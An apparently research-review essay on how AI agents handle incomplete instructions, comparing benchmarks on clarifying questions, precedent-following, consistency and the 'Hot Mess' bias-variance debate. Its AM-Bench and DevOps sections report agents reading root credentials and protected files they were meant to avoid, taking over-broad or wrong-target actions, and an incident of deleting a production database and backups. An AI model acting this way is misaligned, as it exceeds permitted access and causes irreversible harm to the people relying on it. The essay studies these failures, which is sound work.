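The table shows results for 100 shortened instructions from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that require tools from many outside services. An instruction counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

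| Model | Solved with complete instructions | Solved without asking | Solved with ask_user | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Every model gained at least 21 points, but none matched its score with complete instructions. The gains were smaller elsewhere, ranging from 4.2 to 7.1 points on the simulated office tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real software, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points, Gemini 3 Pro gained 4, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gained nothing. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question on those repairs, yet its score on the checkpoints that measure partial progress was still 7 points higher with the tool available. Some of the smaller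 gains may therefore be due to chance.

GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% to 97% of its attempts, depending on the benchmark. Pu and colleagues had a language model review the attempts that included questions, and it found excessive questioning in 38% of those by GPT-5.2 and 8% to 22% of those by the other models. The Gemini models tended to ask too little. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro asked in 18% of attempts and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. The reviewing model judged that they asked too little in 27% and 31% of the attempts it reviewed, compared with 21% to 25% for the other models. That comparison probably understates the difference, because it leaves out every attempt in which an agent asked nothing.

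Pu and colleagues tested the effect of telling an agent to ask questions, beyond just giving it a way to ask. They did this by adding a note about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions. The table shows the gain in checkpoints passed compared with having no way to ask, based on 300 attempts per version.

| Note about the user | Questions asked | Gain in checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| none | 186 | 23.3 points |
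| is waiting to answer, so don't guess | 266 | 25.6 points |
| is busy but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| is very busy, so interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

Telling the agent not to guess led to 43% more questions but a gain of only 2.3 points. Discouraging questions reduced their number by a third and led to a drop of 6.6 points. An instruction to ask evidently does little for a model that already asks in most attempts. It might do more for one that rarely asks, but Pu and colleagues ran this test only with Sonnet.

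These experiments show that asking leads to more correct choices, but not whether it leads to more consistent ones. Suppose an agent fails all three attempts without the tool and succeeds in one of three with it. The instruction now counts as solved, although the attempts agree less than before. Whether the agent asks can also vary between runs. Gemini 3 Flash asked in half of its MCP-Atlas attempts, so two runs of the same instruction could differ on this up to 50% of the time. GPT-5.2 nearly always asked, which users may find tiresome but which lowers that limit to about 6%.

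### Which gaps lead to a question?

An agent can only ask about a gap it notices, and the wording of the instruction affects whether it notices. In a test with one model, Gemini 3 Flash, Pu and colleagues replaced a piece of information with a vague phrase such as "the file" instead of deleting it. They found that vague phrases could be especially harmful because agents often made confident, wrong assumptions about them, while a deletion sometimes made it clear that something was missing.

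AM-Bench seems to contradict this finding, since agents succeeded less often when information was missing than when it was ambiguous. But nobody answered the agents' questions in that benchmark, so a run that stopped to ask usually failed. Huang and colleagues therefore estimated what answers would have achieved. For each run, the estimated success is

(1 − C)J + CF,

where C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 otherwise, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise, and F is the same agent's average success on the task with complete instructions. In other words, a run that asked gets the score the agent would typically have achieved if it had known everything from the start.

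| Instruction | Observed success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous restrictions | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing restrictions | 0.0% | 3.2% |

For goals, the estimate agrees with Pu's finding that vague information is a greater handicap than missing information. Agents given no goal often asked for one, while agents given a vague goal more often picked an interpretation and carried on. A user who can answer questions may therefore do better to leave the goal out than to hint at it. For context, missing information is still the greater handicap.

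Agents asked about missing restrictions in only about 4% of runs, a rough estimate from the published figures. No run with missing restrictions succeeded, so the whole estimated gain of 3.2 points comes from runs that asked. Those runs are assigned the average success rate for complete instructions, 76.5%, and 3.2/76.5 is about 4%. The same calculation gives at least 32% for missing goals.

This is understandable, because an agent can't proceed without a goal, but it can finish the job without knowing about a rule and so has no reason to stop. A general instruction to "ask if anything is unclear" therefore offers little protection against missing rules, where users may need it most. Huang and colleagues advise users to state first which operations and data the agent may use.

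The harness has a large effect on how often agents ask. Averaged over the six kinds of incomplete instruction and the same five models, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. NullClaw's observed success was 2.3 points below Codex's, but its estimated success with answers was 6.4 points above. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the user supplies everything missing and that the agent then does as well as if it had known it all from the start. Pu's agents received actual answers and usually did less well than that. The estimates also replace individual results with averages, so they can't show whether several runs that received answers would agree.

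### Listing assumptions before acting

An agent that doesn't ask for clarification could still write down its assumptions. Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested a prompt of this kind, which required a model to sort the information into facts, inferences marked as such, and emotional or priority signals before choosing an action. The eight scenarios, all in Korean, described dilemmas from student life with no correct answer. Each model answered each scenario ten times.

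Lee and Park converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how close the ten lists were to their average. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity averaged over 12 recent models rose from 0.952 with a plain prompt to 0.974 with the sorting prompt. Similarity also rose, to 0.962, when models had to fill in irrelevant categories such as color, animal and weather instead, so some of the increase did not come from separating facts from inferences.

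Ten answers can list the same facts in similar words and still recommend different actions. Lee and Park also measured how concentrated the chosen actions were, on a scale from 0 (all equally common) to 1 (always the same). In the experiment with 19 older models, the average was 0.69 with the plain prompt and 0.65 with the sorting prompt, which gives no sign of more consistent choices. Lee and Park set this measure aside because it distinguished poorly between models and conditions, but it is the study's closest measure to a fill distribution.

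The paper also reports that models changed their decisions 82% less often, but this figure compares two versions of the sorting prompt. In the version that showed the model its first answer before it decided again, the decision changed 6.9% of the time, compared with 38.5% in the other. A model can easily repeat a decision it can see, but an agent has no access to decisions from its other runs. With a plain prompt, the rate was 8.0%, so the sorting prompt improved on ordinary prompting by at most about one percentage point. That comparison is rough because the paper doesn't make clear whether the plain-prompt runs followed the same procedure.

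Lee and Park don't claim that the decisions were better, and the study couldn't have shown this because its scenarios had no correct answers. It doesn't show that choices became more consistent or more correct, and it didn't test agents that used tools or changed files. One of the authors has applied for patents on parts of the method.

A list of assumptions could still be useful if someone reads it in time. An agent that writes "I take old to mean 30 days, and I will delete the files" gives the administrator a chance to object, if it waits for a reply. But an agent can list only the assumptions it recognises, and if it takes deletion for granted, it may not mention it. In the closest test among these studies, a small one, Pu and colleagues compared four ways of prompting GPT-5.2 on the office tasks. When they made the agent write a plan first, it asked questions in 80% of attempts, more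 than with any other prompt. Planning gave the best results on the instructions that agents couldn't complete without help, but the simplest prompt had the highest overall success.

### Existing work as an unwritten instruction

Agents also take guidance from the files they find. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how much existing code influences a coding agent's choices. The researchers asked four agents to add a function to a small web app for managing tasks. The request left a detail open, such as whether the function should return a task's ID as a number or as text, and hidden tests accepted either. The study covered six such choices. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in Codex. Each agent ran 15 times under each condition.

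When the application contained no relevant examples, the agents made the same default choice in 359 of 360 runs. All four preferred the most direct option, such as returning the ID as the number already stored. So a gap in an instruction doesn't have to cause variation. When all the existing code used the opposite option, the agents followed the code in 359 of 360 runs. The request had told them to follow existing conventions, so they were partly obeying an instruction.

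Choices varied when the existing code mixed the two options. In every case in the table, three files in another part of the application used the baseline option. The alternative option appeared in none, some or all of the three files most closely related to the new function. The last column, calculated from the published counts, is the average chance that two runs of the same agent would choose differently.

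| Related files with the alternative | Runs that used the alternative | Two runs differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 of 3 | 21% | 18% |
| 2 of 3 | 49% | 23% |
| 3 of 3 | 96% | 4% |

Mixed precedents can therefore make previously consistent choices inconsistent. The disagreement was also concentrated in certain choices. With two files out of three, both GPT agents returned text IDs in 14 of 15 runs, while none of the four agents switched to the alternative name for a true-or-false field more than once.

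The location of the examples mattered as much as their number. In one test with GPT-6 Sol, two of the three related files used text IDs. Changing which two moved the agent from using text in none of 15 runs to using it in all 15. A developer who reran the agent with either arrangement would see consistent choices. When the related files disagreed with examples in the other part of the application, the agents followed the examples in that other part in only 1.2% of runs.

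Uniform precedents in the existing code make agents' choices more consistent. They make those choices more correct only if the requester wants new work to match the old, which may not be the case if the team now regrets how the old code was written.

### Written rules and examples

To see what would override a precedent, Zhu and colleagues made all the existing code use one option and then asked for the other. They tried this for two of the choices with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol.

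| Guidance in the request | Runs that used the requested option and passed the tests |
|---|---|
| none | 0 of 60 |
| a code example | 38 of 60 |
| a written rule | 59 of 60 |
| both | 60 of 60 |

The example worked every time for GPT-6 Sol. For Sonnet, it worked in none of the 15 runs on the ID format and in 8 of 15 on the other choice, likely because an example shows an option without making clear that it should replace the existing one. The written rule named the option and gave it precedence over existing code. Zhu and colleagues didn't test a rule without that precedence, so some of the rule's advantage may come from it.

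In a separate experiment, the rule worked equally well in a project instruction file, which the harness loads at the start of each run. Agents followed the rule in 60 of 60 runs with either method. Zhu and colleagues then tested such a file in four open-source projects written in three programming languages. The number of runs that used the requested option and passed the tests rose from 0 to 117 of 120.

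This is the strongest evidence in these studies that an explicit instruction can make choices both more consistent and more correct, if "correct" means doing what the requester asked. But it covers one rule at a time. Real instruction files often contain many, and Yang's results suggest that agents would follow each rule less reliably as a result. Zhu and colleagues also cite Gloaguen and colleagues, who found that such files change what agents do but don't generally make them more successful at their tasks.

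### The parts of the input that users don't control

An agent's input can change even when the user's request and the project files stay the same. The harness adds its vendor's instructions, which the user may never see, and the vendor can change them in an update. Such a change can alter the agent's choices.

The vendor can also replace the model. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama on identical prompts. After an update, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for output that was easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May version.

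Stating a requirement therefore gives some protection against changes the user can't see. The shorter prompts that Yang's second method produces lack this protection for the requirements they omit, which the current model happens to meet but the next version may not. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the full list of requirements outside the prompt and checking all of them, stated or not, whenever the model or the prompt changes.

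## Is an agent that always makes the same choice safer?

Whether a stable choice is safer depends mainly on how people find an agent's mistakes. A mistake that appears in every run is easy to find and fix if someone who knows what the requester wanted checks the result, but testers who look only for differences between runs will never find it. Experiments with missing rules and unrequested security measures suggest that agents often repeat the same wrong choice.

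### The case for a predictable agent

People can learn a stable default. An administrator who knows that her agent always treats log files as old after 30 days can rely on that limit and write "older than 90 days" when she needs a longer one. Yang and colleagues mention that even developers who don't mind how a model behaves on some point may want the same behaviour every time, so that users can form a stable idea of what the application does.

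A stable agent is also easier to test. If it makes the same choice in every run, one run on a copy of the machine shows what it will do on the original. If it deletes the files in 70% of runs and archives them in the rest, it may archive them in the test and then delete them on the original.

Repairs to a consistent agent are also easier to confirm. Suppose an agent makes a harmful choice in 10% of runs, and a developer adds a rule against it. The developer needs 29 clean runs to be 95% confident that the fault now occurs less often, because an unrepaired agent would pass 29 runs in a row less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If the fault used to appear in every run, a single clean run is good evidence that the rule had an effect. After an accident, an investigator can reproduce a consistent fault on the first attempt, but needs ten attempts on average to reproduce one that appears in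 10% of runs.

### The case against

Runs that all agree may all be wrong, as in detrimental collapse. When an agent always makes the same choice, the requester sees no sign that the instruction left anything open and has no reason to ask about alternatives. If some runs delete the log files and others archive them, somebody will probably ask which is right.

Reviewers may also get used to a choice they see every day, and a reviewer who approves nearly everything is unlikely to question a familiar choice. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. Anthropic gave approval fatigue as a reason for adding a mode that asks less often. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the requests may be fine, and it doesn't show that a repeated choice gets less scrutiny than a varying one.

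A repeated choice can become a codebase's convention. Zhu and colleagues found that coding agents almost always copy a pattern when all the existing code follows it. An agent that writes the same questionable pattern into every file therefore gives later runs uniform examples to copy.

The most serious objection is that many people use the same model in the same harness, so a consistent agent's wrong default can affect all of them before anyone notices. An inconsistent agent gives some users a harmful result and others a harmless one, and that difference may alert people to the problem.

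### Two agents with the same expected harm

Suppose two agents face the same gap in an instruction. Agent A makes a harmful choice in 10% of its runs, independently each time. Agent B always makes the same choice, and there is a 10% chance that this choice is the harmful one. Before any testing, a single run of either agent has a 10% chance of causing harm.

The table shows how likely various checks are to expose the fault. For B, it assumes that the default is in fact harmful.

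| Check | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer who can recognise the harm inspects one run | 10% | 100% |
| The same reviewer inspects 20 runs | 88% | 100% |
| Someone who can't recognise the harm compares 20 runs | 88% | 0% |

The 88% figure is 1 − 0.9²⁰, the chance that A makes the harmful choice in at least one of 20 runs. A reviewer who knows what to look for will find B's fault in the first run but may miss A's even after checking all 20. A reviewer who doesn't know what to look for can still notice that A's runs differ and ask why, but comparing B's runs won't reveal its fault because B makes the same choice every time.

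Harm in real use depends on how quickly someone notices it. Suppose a developer repairs the agent d runs after the first harmful one. A will eventually cause a first harmful run, then 0.1d more on average before the repair, for a total of 1 + 0.1d. B has a 10% chance of causing 1 + d harmful runs and otherwise causes none, for an average of 0.1 + 0.1d. If the repair is immediate (d = 0), B causes a tenth as much harm as A. If d is 1,000, A averages 101 harmful runs and B averages 100.1, so B's advantage almost disappears. Because d includes every user's runs, it can reach the thousands within hours for a popular agent.

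The two agents also spread the harm differently. If 1,000 people each run the agent once, A will harm about 100 of them, while B will harm either everyone or no one. This matters when people rely on backups. Suppose three servers each hold a copy of the same record, and the harmful choice deletes that copy. If the agent runs on all three, the chance of losing every copy is 0.1% with A (0.1³) and 10% with B.

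The comparison reverses when a single harmful run does all the damage. If the three servers share a password and the harmful choice exposes it, A has a 27% chance of exposing it at least once (1 − 0.9³), while B has a 10% chance. So neither agent is safer in general, even when their expected harm per run is equal.

### Repeated violations of unstated rules

In AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues found that agents that didn't know a task's restrictions never finished the work while respecting them. The agents finished but violated the restrictions in 77.5% of runs, respected them but didn't finish in 4.7%, and violated them without finishing in 17.8%.

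One task was to create a storage bucket, a container for files on a cloud service. With complete instructions, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness finished all three runs without breaking a rule. When the instructions left out the restrictions, it again finished all three, but each time it also read an account profile and a packet of root credentials, both of which it was supposed to leave alone. The user would not have been able to tell this from the finished bucket.

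The objection that the evaluators scored agents on rules the agents had never seen is strong, because the shortened requests did more than omit the rules. In a task about scheduling a meeting, the complete request prohibited access to protected profiles and validation packets, and one tool's description warned that it exposed credentials. The shortened version removed both and told the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful." A human assistant would probably have opened the packet too. Agents nearly always respected the rules when the request stated them, so the failures don't show that agents disregard restrictions.

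Requesters forget to mention rules, but most requests don't point the agent towards the forbidden material, so the 4.7% is a poor estimate of how often agents would respect an unstated rule in ordinary work.

The version with ambiguous restrictions is a fairer test. In the scheduling task, it still barred agents from retrieving material that was clearly secret or contained credentials, but the tool descriptions presented the validation packet as part of completing the submission. Across all tasks, agents respected the intended restrictions in 46.6% of runs.

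Each version of the instructions has 960 groups of three repeated runs, and the published rates show how often runs in the same group agreed.

| Instruction | All three runs broke a rule | One or two runs did | Share of groups with a violation in which the runs differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.4% | 2.4% | 85% |
| Ambiguous restrictions | 44.4% | 18.9% | 30% |
| Missing restrictions | 91.5% | 6.5% | 7% |

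Comparing the outcomes of three runs would have exposed most violations when the instructions were complete, because violations were rare and usually didn't recur. When the instructions omitted the restrictions, almost every group of three runs contained a violation, but the comparison would have exposed very few of them.

These figures are limited evidence of stability. An agent that breaks a rule in 90% of its runs will do so in three runs out of three 73% of the time, so three matching runs don't prove that an agent always behaves the same way. Two runs with the same verdict can also break different rules or open different protected files. A tester could find some of these differences by comparing complete access logs.

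### Acting on the wrong object

Ji and colleagues tested for mistakes that can do more damage than reading a file. They built 69 families of tasks from DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software, and based each family on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. Each family has 32 wordings, for a total of 2,208 instructions. The wordings vary in how clearly they state the intended action, how precisely they identify its target and whether a mistake would affect a shared or production system. The files, tools and correct action stay the same within each family.

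A script compares the environment before and after each run. It records a wrong target if the agent changed an object other than the intended one, and an over-broad action if the agent did more than the task required. An example of an over-broad action is deleting the right branch of a code repository with a command that also removes others. The table gives the share of runs with each kind of mistake.

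| Harness and model | Wrong target | Over-broad action | Either, all runs | Either, runs in which the agent acted | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 13.1% | 24.9% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 15.8% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 20.3% | 31.0% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 24.3% | 31.4% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |
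| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 31.8% | 44.4% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |

The abstract describes 55.8% to 67.8% as a share of all runs, but that range covers only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. That is still high, although many of the instructions were deliberately vague and the agents had no one to confirm their actions. The script accepts only one action per task as correct, so it may count a few reasonable alternatives as mistakes.

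The paper doesn't report repeated runs of the same instruction, so its rates can't distinguish agent A from agent B. Codex made one of these mistakes in 32.6% of runs. It might make them on about a third of the instructions every time, or on every instruction about a third of the time. Comparing runs wouldn't reveal the mistakes in the first case, and in the second, one successful test would be very weak evidence that the agent would handle the same instruction correctly again.

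Agents were hardly more careful when the instruction described a shared or production system. They acted in 64.0% of those runs, compared with 65.5% when the consequences would stay local. The kind of task mattered much more. Over-broad actions occurred in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs in seven of the nine areas, but in 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring. The last figure is less certain because Ji and colleagues had few tasks in that area.

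In those two areas, an agent changes systems that many people use, so one run can harm all of them. An inconsistent agent then loses the advantage of making a given mistake in only some runs. Some mistakes also can't be repaired later, so being able to reproduce them helps little. In the 2026 PocketOS incident, an agent working on a test environment reportedly deleted the company's production database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that depended on them.

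### Security measures nobody asked for

*The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) gives clearer evidence about repeated choices. In its experiment, Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.4, each built a web application from six requests given in a row. The requests covered user accounts, file uploads, search, administrator functions, messages from an outside service and preparation for public use. They described the features but left many security decisions open. Each agent built the application three times with FastAPI, a Python framework, and three times with Next.js, a JavaScript framework, for a total of 12 sessions.

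Ong and Vikati then ran 33 automated attacks and checks on each application. Of these, 25 tested stated requirements, such as rejecting requests from users who haven't logged in. The other eight tested protections that the instructions hadn't mentioned.

| Unrequested protection | Sessions that included it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Doesn't reveal which email addresses have accounts | 12 |
| Prevents access to files outside the intended folder | 12 |
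| Handles negative page numbers safely | 12 |
| Rejects a weak password, such as a single letter | 3 |
| Slows down repeated failed logins | 0 |
| Three security headers, which tell browsers to restrict risky behaviour | 0 for each |

Seven of the eight results were the same in all 12 sessions, and four of those seven were missing protections. The sessions covered two companies' agents and two frameworks, so a developer who asked the other agent for a second opinion would have found the same protections missing. Only the handling of weak passwords varied. Three of the six Next.js applications rejected them, and none of the FastAPI applications did.

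Twelve sessions are a small sample. Even if all 12 count as runs of one system, an omission seen in every session might not occur in up to 22% of further runs, at 95% confidence. A single combination of agent and framework had only three runs, which raises that limit to 63%. Some omissions may also not be faults, since some companies limit login attempts in separate software in front of the application. But the last request asked for an application ready for public use, so a developer might reasonably expect it to resist password guessing.

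Ong and Vikati ran several security scanners, which search code for known weaknesses, but none reported a problem in any session. A missing protection may leave no suspicious line for a scanner to find. An attack did work as a check, since twenty rapid failed logins would have exposed the missing limit in any one of the 12 applications, just as one informed inspection exposes agent B's fault. A developer who knew to run that test could then add one line to the instructions. Without the test, a developer could have generated the application many times and not discovered the problem.

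An agent can also get the same test results from run to run while making different choices. All three of Codex's FastAPI applications scored 92% on the stated requirements and passed the same number of unrequested checks. In two of them, Codex used an established library for the signed tokens that show a user has logged in, but in the third it wrote this code itself. That code compares signatures in a way that could, in theory, let an attacker learn about them from the response time, and it doesn't check which signing method a token claims to use. A reviewer who read only one of the three applications would probably not have seen it.

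The consistency also depended on the framework. Claude Code met 96% of the stated requirements in every FastAPI session, but between 60% and 92% with Next.js. Codex scored between 56% and 88% with Next.js. In two of its three Next.js sessions, Claude Code allowed program files to be uploaded even though the request permitted only two kinds of data file. Ong and Vikati attribute about half of the average difference between the frameworks to safeguards that FastAPI supplies automatically. An agent can therefore look dependable in one project because other software supplies the safeguards, then behave less consistently in the next.

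### Defaults that last until the next update

Users who have learned an agent's default can rely on it only until the model changes. Yang and colleagues compared successive model versions and found that most updates improved behaviour or left it almost unchanged, but compliance fell in 22.9% of cases. Compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones.

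A developer with 20 unstated requirements would therefore see compliance with about one of them fall by more than a fifth of its previous level at each update (20 × 0.059 ≈ 1.2). Updates can affect quite ordinary requirements. Between May and August 2024, GPT-4o became 14% less likely to mention customer support information when the prompt didn't ask for it. A developer who had tested the May version would have had no reason to expect this, and might not even have known that the provider had changed the model.

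These figures measure how often outputs met a requirement, so they don't show how many of the affected choices had been stable before. But they weaken two of the arguments for stability. A user's knowledge of a default can go out of date without warning, and one test run predicts the next only if both use the same version. Updates can also replace a bad default with a good one for every user at once, which is harder to do with faults that appear at random.

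### The "Hot Mess" dispute

The difference between agents A and B resembles a distinction that statisticians draw between bias and variance. Bias is a consistent deviation from the correct result, and variance is the spread of results around their own average. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use the distinction to ask how advanced AI systems will fail. A system might consistently pursue a goal that nobody intended, or it might be a "hot mess" whose failures serve no goal. They divide a model's error as

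error = bias² + variance

and define error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance. The share is 0 if a model makes identical mistakes every time, and 1 if its average result is right and all its error comes from variation around it.

When a choice is either harmful or harmless, a harmful run can be scored as 1 and a harmless run as 0, with 0 as the target. An agent that makes the harmful choice with probability p then has an error of p, a squared bias of p² and a variance of p(1 − p). Its error-incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, is 1 − p.

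| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, harmful in 10% of runs at every gap | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| B, always harmful at one gap in ten | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |

The measure thus distinguishes between two agents that have the same total error. Hägele and colleagues sampled each question at least 30 times, using models that included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks ranged from science questions to software repairs. On questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions, more of their error came from variance. Within a single question, the longer half of the attempts also varied more than the shorter half, with similar accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their error-incoherence was the same or higher, though that trend was noisy.

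They also averaged the probabilities from several samples of o4-mini. This reduced the variance in proportion to the number of samples but didn't change the bias. The result agrees with the evidence on voting, which can remove an occasional mistake but not one that every run makes.

Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that when capable systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics on the forum LessWrong thought this prediction went much too far. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the paper gave "incoherence" a narrow technical meaning and then drew conclusions that depend on its ordinary meaning. He also argued that no outcome of these experiments could have justified the paper's claims about future AI.

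In the comments on that post, one of the paper's authors largely accepted the first point and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The measure covers only whether separate samples make the same errors, not how many errors a model makes or whether the errors within one run fit together. Another reply included the concession that a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" where an earlier abstract had "incoherence". The authors still defend their main results, and argue that a system whose rare failures vary is less dangerous than one whose failures all push in the same direction.

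The name caused trouble because error-incoherence, which equals 1 − p, can rise as an agent becomes more consistent. If developers reduce agent A's harmful runs from 10% to 1%, its error-incoherence rises from 90% to 99%, even though the agent is safer and two runs now differ about 2% of the time instead of 18%. Error-incoherence measures a share of the error, not its total size.

Two other posts question what the experiments can show. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models tested, so they can't support conclusions about those models. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. For example, two runs may differ because the instruction allows two readings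 or because the agent lost track of a clear instruction in one of them. Stating the missing requirement would help only in the first case.

Hägele and colleagues found that variance dominates on long tasks, but they chose tasks with well-defined targets and believe that poorly specified goals played no meaningful part in their results. Their finding therefore doesn't show that agents will fill gaps in instructions inconsistently. Hägele and colleagues expect bias to dominate where developers have trained a model towards a goal that differs from the intended one, because other sources of error would shrink as models improve. An incomplete instruction is a different problem from a badly chosen training goal, but the same reasoning may apply. A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes in carrying out its reading of a request, but that reading can still differ from what the requester intended.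 More capable agents might therefore become more like agent B, at least at gaps where they share a strong default.

Second, an evaluator can calculate variance from the runs alone, but calculating bias requires knowing what the right result would have been. In the log-file example, the agent deletes the files in 70% of runs and archives them in 30%, so the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, whatever the administrator wanted. If she wanted an archive, the error is 0.70, and 30% of it comes from variance. If she wanted the files deleted, the error is 0.30, and 70% of it comes from variance. The same twenty runs can count as mostly biased or mostly "incoherent" depending on what she wanted, and the instruction didn't state that, so the evaluator has to ask her.
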